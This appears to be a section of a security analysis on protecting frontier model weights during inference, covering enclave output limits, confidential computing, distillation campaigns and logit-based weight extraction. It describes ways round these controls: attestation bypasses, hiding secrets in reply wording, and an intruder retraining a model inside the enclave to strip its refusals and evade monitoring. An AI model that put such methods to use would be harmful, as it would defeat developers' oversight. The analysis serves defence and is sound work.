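Hardware limits how fast data can leave each weight enclave, and anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to prevent theft even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attempt. They state that this assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and they require other controls where it isn't. The assumption is false for a service that sends 1 TB of uncompressed text a day, because three days of replies are as large as a 3 TB model.

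The draft gives no specific limit, since it depends on the model's size and the expected attackers. Suppose a developer wants the theft of a 3 TB model to take at least five years, even if the thief can shrink the weights 3.5-fold. The limit is then 0.47 GB a day, or about 43,000 bits per second. That is enough for about five million 500-token replies a day if the replies are compressed to 1.45 bits per token, or about 235,000 if they are uncompressed.

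Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under the limit. The server can remove the model's reasoning from its replies, combine many results into one, or send out only a high-level plan for a weaker model outside the weight enclave to carry out. If a 100-token plan replaces 2,000 tokens of finished code, the output falls by 95 percent. Sending a plan should work better than the yes-or-no questions described earlier, because a plan can contain an idea the weaker model would not have thought to ask about. But the finished code will also contain the weaker model's mistakes.

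The draft makes no provision for outside users, and several of its rules would make a public service difficult. It lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since a rival could use them to train a similar model. It also requires the developer to hold all outside data, explicitly including prompts, in a separate staging area until the data passes screening for malicious content. Human reviewers check all or a sample of what the screening flags. If a service received 500 million prompts a day and the screening flagged one in a thousand, reviewing every flagged prompt at a minute each would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Thiergart and colleagues say that existing screening methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

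Still, the edge of a weight enclave has the same basic task as a public crossing, so a public service could reuse the signed code, the hardware limit and the shortened replies. It would lose the second boundary, because data stolen from a weight enclave remains inside an isolated network, whereas data stolen through a public crossing reaches the internet.

### Decrypting weights only inside attested hardware

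A developer can also isolate the weights within a single machine, using a technique called confidential computing. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The machine loads the inference program into the TEE, where debugging tools don't work and even the operating system can't read the memory.
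2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs.
4. If they match, the key server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the program in the TEE can use it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering prompts.

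The main processor and the AI chip both need protection. Some AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, have built-in TEE features. A developer can also connect an ordinary AI chip to the main processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because data passes between the two unencrypted.

Confidential computing protects the weights from a cloud company's staff, from other programs on the machine and from an attacker who has taken over the operating system. It makes it much harder to gain the access assumed so far, where the attacker can already read the weights, but does little against someone who has gained it. A malicious prompt that exploits a bug in the inference program gives the attacker control inside the TEE, where the weights are unencrypted. The attestation would still look correct, because it shows only which program the hardware loaded.

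Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into flaws in the technology itself and mistakes by whoever builds the service. Flaws in the technology include leaks through shared processor components, tampering during manufacture, theft of the keys that sign attestations, and physical attacks on memory. Thiergart and colleagues add that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor's TEE for some protections, and that commercial makers don't claim their products resist physical attacks. They also describe a "composition attack", in which a compromised host runs individually approved operations in a sequence that copies the weights out.

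The builders' mistakes are often easier to exploit:

- An attacker who takes over a cloud administrator's account may be able to edit the key server's policy and simply request the key.
- A developer may retire a faulty inference program but forget to remove it from the approved list. The attacker can then load the old version, exploit its known flaw and receive the key legitimately.
- If the TEE can run in debug mode with the real weights, an attacker can probably read them.
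- A compromised build system can insert malicious code before the hardware ever computes a fingerprint.

For especially risky models with strictly controlled access, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine has to load the weights. They say RAND's 2024 requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively mean generating the key inside the TEE and never letting it out.

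Encrypted weights are worth stealing too, since a thief can store them and decrypt them later after getting a stolen key or finding a better way to break the encryption. Output limits therefore also have to cover the storage servers.

### How much the protection slows a model

Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran models of three sizes on an H100 with and without its confidential mode. On average, confidential mode reduced the number of queries answered per second by 22 percent with a 3-billion-weight model, but by only 0.3 percent with a 32-billion-weight one. The main processor and the AI chip have to encrypt what they send each other, which slows a large model proportionally less because it does much more computing for each exchange. Checking the attestations added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

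The overhead grew considerably when the chip handled 32 or more requests at once. Biderman and colleagues call that many simultaneous requests unusual for chat, but a busy service might well handle that many to save money. Frontier models also run on many chips, and the links between those chips need encryption too. The tests didn't measure the overhead of encrypting those links, so the total for a frontier service is uncertain, though the trend with model size is encouraging.

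### Private replies that the guard can't read

Companies mostly sell confidential computing as a way to protect customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere was offering a service in which neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see what customers send. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak anything. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

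The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if only the TEE can decrypt the weights, a thief has to break the same protections that keep users' conversations private. Money spent on privacy then also helps protect the weights.

But the two goals conflict at the outbound crossing. In a fully private service, the TEE encrypts each reply for the customer, so the guard can't inspect it, and a compromised program in the TEE could fill the whole reply with stolen data. Recomputation also fails, because the log contains only encrypted text. A byte limit still works, but inspection and recomputation can no longer reinforce it.

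The developer can avoid this by ending the customer's encryption at the crossing and giving up the promise that nobody else can read the conversation. Alternatively, it can run the guard and the checking server in their own TEEs and publish the code, so that customers can verify what happens to their text. That would preserve most of the privacy but make the systems at the boundary more complicated.

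Privacy products have also had some bad publicity. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using the secrets. OpenRouter afterwards disconnected three providers, one of which apparently ran only on TEEs. Three providers are too few to support a conclusion about the technology, and a prompt can leak before it reaches the TEE.

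Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run models on dedicated servers owned by other companies while protecting both the model and the data. The company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

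*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses chips built to run a single model, with its weights fixed in the hardware. Such a chip would be close to the sealed box that RAND wanted in 2024, but the developer would need new chips for every new model.

### Government clouds, where the users are inside

An intelligence analyst who uses a model on a classified network works inside the isolated domain. The prompt and reply never cross to a public network, which avoids most of the problems with compressing, padding and timing replies.

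Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. It combines several older sets of government security rules. SL5 starts from IL6 and adds controls for frontier AI, according to the *SL5 Control Catalog*. A developer that already serves a model at IL6 would have done some of the work for SL5.

To steal weights from an isolated network, a thief needs an accomplice with a security clearance and a way to carry data out of the building. Within the network, servers might be able to send replies without limits on data volume, so a compromised server could quickly pass the weights to an analyst's computer. Guarding the exits and vetting staff then matter more than limiting network traffic.

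The developer also hands a copy of its weights to a customer whose administrators it doesn't employ. Fortanix, which sells encryption products, warns that ordinary systems can't stop privileged insiders from extracting weights once a server has loaded them into memory. It offers to keep the weights encrypted during inference. That protects them from many insiders, but the customer still controls the keys, which it generates and stores inside the classified network. Maintenance is also awkward because the developer's engineers may not have clearance to read their own model's logs.

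Few companies could require their customers to work in a guarded building. A bank or drug company might accept a room with a few terminals for its most sensitive work, but would probably use a weaker model at its own desks for everything else.

### Serving the strongest model to a few vetted customers

A developer can offer its strongest model to a limited number of customers whose identities it checks, as a middle option between a classified network and a public chatbot. RAND recommends this kind of user. Cohere already gives each Model Vault customer separate servers, and NVIDIA's new product also uses dedicated machines, so some of the commercial equipment for this exists.

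The main advantage is low volume. The 20 or so AI safety researchers in Rinberg and colleagues' rough count, who use agents heavily, each received about 35 MB a day. The table shows what different numbers of such users would need if replies took up 1.45 bits per token, and how long a thief who used the whole allowance would take to steal a 3 TB model:

| Heavy users | Plain text per day | Compressed replies per day | Time to steal 3 TB | If the thief shrinks the weights 3.5-fold |
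|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 GB | 0.16 GB | 52 years | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 35 GB | 1.6 GB | 5.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 350 GB | 16 GB | 190 days | 54 days |
| 100,000 | 3.5 TB | 160 GB | 19 days | 5 days |

With 1,000 users, the compressed replies come to about 48 GB a month, just under the 50 GB that RAND allowed in 2024 for a completely isolated network. But RAND also wanted several people to approve whatever leaves the network, which no chat service could do for each reply.

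Vetting makes it harder for accomplices to get accounts, but a state with a billion dollars to spend could still hack a customer or plant an employee at one. If each of 1,000 users had an equal share of the limit, one stolen account would receive 1.6 MB a day, and copying even the shrunken weights through it would take almost 1,500 years. But a thief who also controlled the gateway could collect data from every user's replies, and the times in the table would apply again.

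Because volume is low, the developer can also recompute every reply instead of a sample, have engineers investigate each error, and keep the key server offline most of the time. Customers with long research tasks may not mind waiting a few minutes for a checked answer.

The developer gives up most of the revenue it could earn from the model, and will feel pressure to admit more customers. The number of users can also grow while the list of customers stays short, because the table counts people, not companies. Twenty vetted companies with 500 heavy users each would bring the total to 10,000, and a thief who compresses the weights would then need less than two months to steal them.

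## What can still be taken through correct answers

Even if recomputation guaranteed that every reply was exactly what the model should have produced, a rival could still train another model on the replies customers receive. A thief who gives up on the full weights may also try to take something much smaller from the inference servers, or may run the model where it is.

### Training another model on the replies

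Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. Developers often do it with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each original answer was 1,000 tokens long, the 5,000 answers took up about 20 MB.

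A collection that small fits under any output limit a public service could operate with. Recomputing the answers doesn't help either, since it only confirms that they are genuine.

Even restricting replies to a short list doesn't prevent distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. The grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A grade from 0 to 100 carries 6.7 bits, far too little to steal weights, but a few hundred thousand grades could teach another model a lot.

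### How much copying goes on

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of getting around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, and that this campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The last column of the table assumes 500-token replies, though coding exchanges are often longer.

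| Company | When Anthropic saw it | Exchanges with Claude | Text received |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 GB |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | 3.4 million | 6.8 GB |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | 13 million | 26 GB |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 300 GB |

According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output.

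In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses the four companies in the table and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies bought access through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations".

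The advisory is less precise than Anthropic's figures. At 500 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's campaign alone would come to about 75 billion tokens. Some of the advisory's details also look wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September 2025.

### How much the copying explains

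The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and infer this partly from the scale of the campaigns. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use.

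Anthropic makes a more modest claim than the agencies do, saying that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

The volumes show that the copying was large, but not how much the student models gained from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the published figures. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American answers, and the companies best placed to do that have little reason to publish the result.

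### Why a guard can't recognise it

Anthropic describes seeing prompts such as one instructing the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write the same prompt. It looked suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, likewise warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that every common method of hostile distillation also has harmless uses.

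The guard can't easily detect such patterns, because it has access only to request numbers. Detection has to happen at the gateway, which has the account information but is also the machine most exposed to attack. A service that encrypts conversations so that the developer can't read them would also lose much of this evidence.

Volume per account isn't a clear signal either, because a distiller's account can look like that of a fairly quiet business customer. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba averaged about 860 exchanges per account per day, or 1.7 MB of text at 500 tokens per exchange. In Rinberg and colleagues' rough count, AI safety researchers each received about 35 MB a day.

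### What a distilled copy lacks

A distilled model learns mainly from the questions its makers ask the original model. The Frontier Model Forum says the result depends partly on how many outputs they collect and how much computing power they have for training. AsiaOne describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system, and says it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

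Stolen weights contain all the model's abilities, including those the thief hasn't discovered yet. The thief also gets the probability of every possible token and the model's internal calculations, so a stolen model is a much better teacher for distillation than one behind an API. Distillers using an API usually don't see the teacher's full reasoning either. DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Keeping the reasoning inside the isolated domain, which developers may do anyway to reduce output, makes distillation somewhat harder.

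Neither distillation nor weight theft reliably preserves the developer's safeguards. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack them from the start, so their makers may not need to remove them by retraining, as they would with stolen weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers linked to China's military have already used output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for distillation.

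The developer can also limit the damage from distillation by cutting off the distiller's access, which stops the student model from learning more from the teacher. It can't do this once its weights are stolen. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that continued access was valuable.

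### Recovering part of a model by asking

A customer could once recover some of the actual weights through ordinary queries. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Their attack uses the model's last step, which computes the score of every token:

z = W h

Here h is a list of d numbers that the model computes from the text so far, and W is a matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If d is 1,024 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, all 50,000 scores depend on 1,024 numbers. An attacker who collects the scores for 1,024 suitably varied prompts will find that every new set of scores is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. This reveals d, and the collected scores also determine W up to a change of coordinates.

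OpenAI's API returned scores for only a few top tokens. But it let customers raise the score of any token, so the researchers could push each token into the top few and work out its original score. For less than $20, they recovered the whole matrix for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found d for GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

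OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack never reached the layers before the last one, which hold most of a large model's weights. Removing probability scores from answers at the crossing blocks the fastest version of the attack. A slower version works without those scores, so the inbound crossing should also reject requests that adjust the scores of individual tokens.

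### Secrets of a few kilobytes

Recomputation can't yet remove all the data hidden in the wording of replies, because honest servers sometimes choose different tokens when the top scores are nearly equal. At the 0.02 bits per token used earlier, sending a 10-kilobyte secret (80,000 bits) takes 4 million tokens. An account that receives as much text as one of those researchers would collect it in 11 hours. The table gives the times for other targets, and for a thief who controls the gateway and can use every reply from a service that sends 1 TB a day.

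| Target | Size | Tokens needed | One heavy account | Every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 12,800 | 2 minutes | Under a second |
| One page of notes | 3 kB | 1.2 million | 3 hours | Under a second |
| Short program or design document | 10 kB | 4 million | 11 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| Private adapter | 100 MB | 40 billion | 12.5 years | 4 hours |
| Model weights | 3 TB | 1,200 trillion | 375,000 years | 13 years |

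The leak might not stay hidden that long. Four million tokens are 8,000 replies of 500 tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested streams of only 250 replies. But a thief with 32 compromised servers could take 250 replies from each, so a monitor that keeps a separate total for every server would have no more replies to analyze per total than in those tests.

An AI company's most valuable small secrets may be its research ideas. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) examines techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of ideas could reach the same performance using about a third of the computing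 power.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of these ideas fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. They list 44 ways an attacker could get them, and the people they consulted considered spies and careless employees a serious risk at every level of attacker. A network boundary can't stop a researcher from revealing an idea at a conference. Their report mainly recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people and machines hold a complete idea.

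A serving enclave can follow that advice fairly easily, because it doesn't need training code, research notes or experimental results. It can't keep out everything, since the inference software reveals the model's architecture and the weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The developer should also be careful about including internal code or documents in the training data, because a customer may be able to get at their contents just by asking. The reply would pass every check because it would be the model's correct output.

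### Using the model where it is

An intruder who controls an inference server can run the model without taking it out of the enclave. Recomputation checks only the replies that leave the enclave, so text that stays inside never appears in the log. The intruder could also retrain a copy inside the enclave to remove its refusals, then use it to look for software flaws, including flaws in the crossing.

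Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole a company's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. They had much weaker access than an intruder inside the enclave would have, because their requests still went through Anthropic's ordinary service, where its monitoring applied. An intruder inside the enclave would avoid that monitoring and could remove the model's refusals with some retraining.

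This is still less harmful than theft. The intruder has to share the developer's chips, can get results out only through the crossing, and loses access to the model once the developer finds and shuts down the compromised servers. A thief with the weights can keep running them for years. But some of the worst uses need little time or output. A program that exploits a software flaw might take up 10 kB, which would take 11 hours to get out, according to the table above.

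Metering computation could expose such use. The crossings measure how many requests come in and how much text goes out, so the developer can estimate how much work the chips should have done and compare that with the power they drew. Like the meter for outgoing data, the power meter has to be outside the servers.

Small amounts of misuse would be hard to detect, however. One percent of a service that generates 2.9 million tokens a second is 29,000 tokens a second, enough to run 580 copies of the model continuously at 50 tokens a second each. The estimate of expected power use could easily be off by more than one percent, because prompts vary in length and the model's hidden reasoning varies even more. If the server reports how much reasoning each request took, an intruder can exaggerate the amount to account for the extra power. The developer could have the server commit to the full reasoning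 text, then recompute samples of it inside the enclave. Switching off spare machines would also leave less idle capacity to misuse.

### What helps, and how well

The main defences against distillation are checking who customers are, limiting what each account can do and looking for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says it has tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, built classifiers that detect distillation, and begun sharing technical clues with other companies. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

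Some evidence suggests that detection works. Anthropic traced campaigns to particular companies through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and details in the requests, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Stopping the campaigns seems harder. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with other customers' traffic. The campaign attributed to Alibaba came after Anthropic announced its new defences in February, and was about nine times as large as the three earlier campaigns combined. Part of that increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can count only what it finds.

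Limits on each account help mostly when accounts are scarce. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, a distiller would need about 16,000 accounts to collect 151 million exchanges in three months, which the largest proxy network could provide. If the developer serves only a few vetted customers and the distiller controls ten accounts, each would have to make about 164,000 exchanges a day, and that volume would probably draw questions.

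The agencies also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Honest customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. In an isolated service, an altered reply would also look like tampering when the trusted server recomputed it. To avoid this, the gateway would have to make the change by adding an instruction to the prompt before the prompt crossed the boundary.

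Small campaigns may get past all these defences. A rival who wanted only 5,000 good answers could collect them from one account in a month, at about 170 a day. The smallest of the three campaigns Anthropic described in February was 30 times that size.
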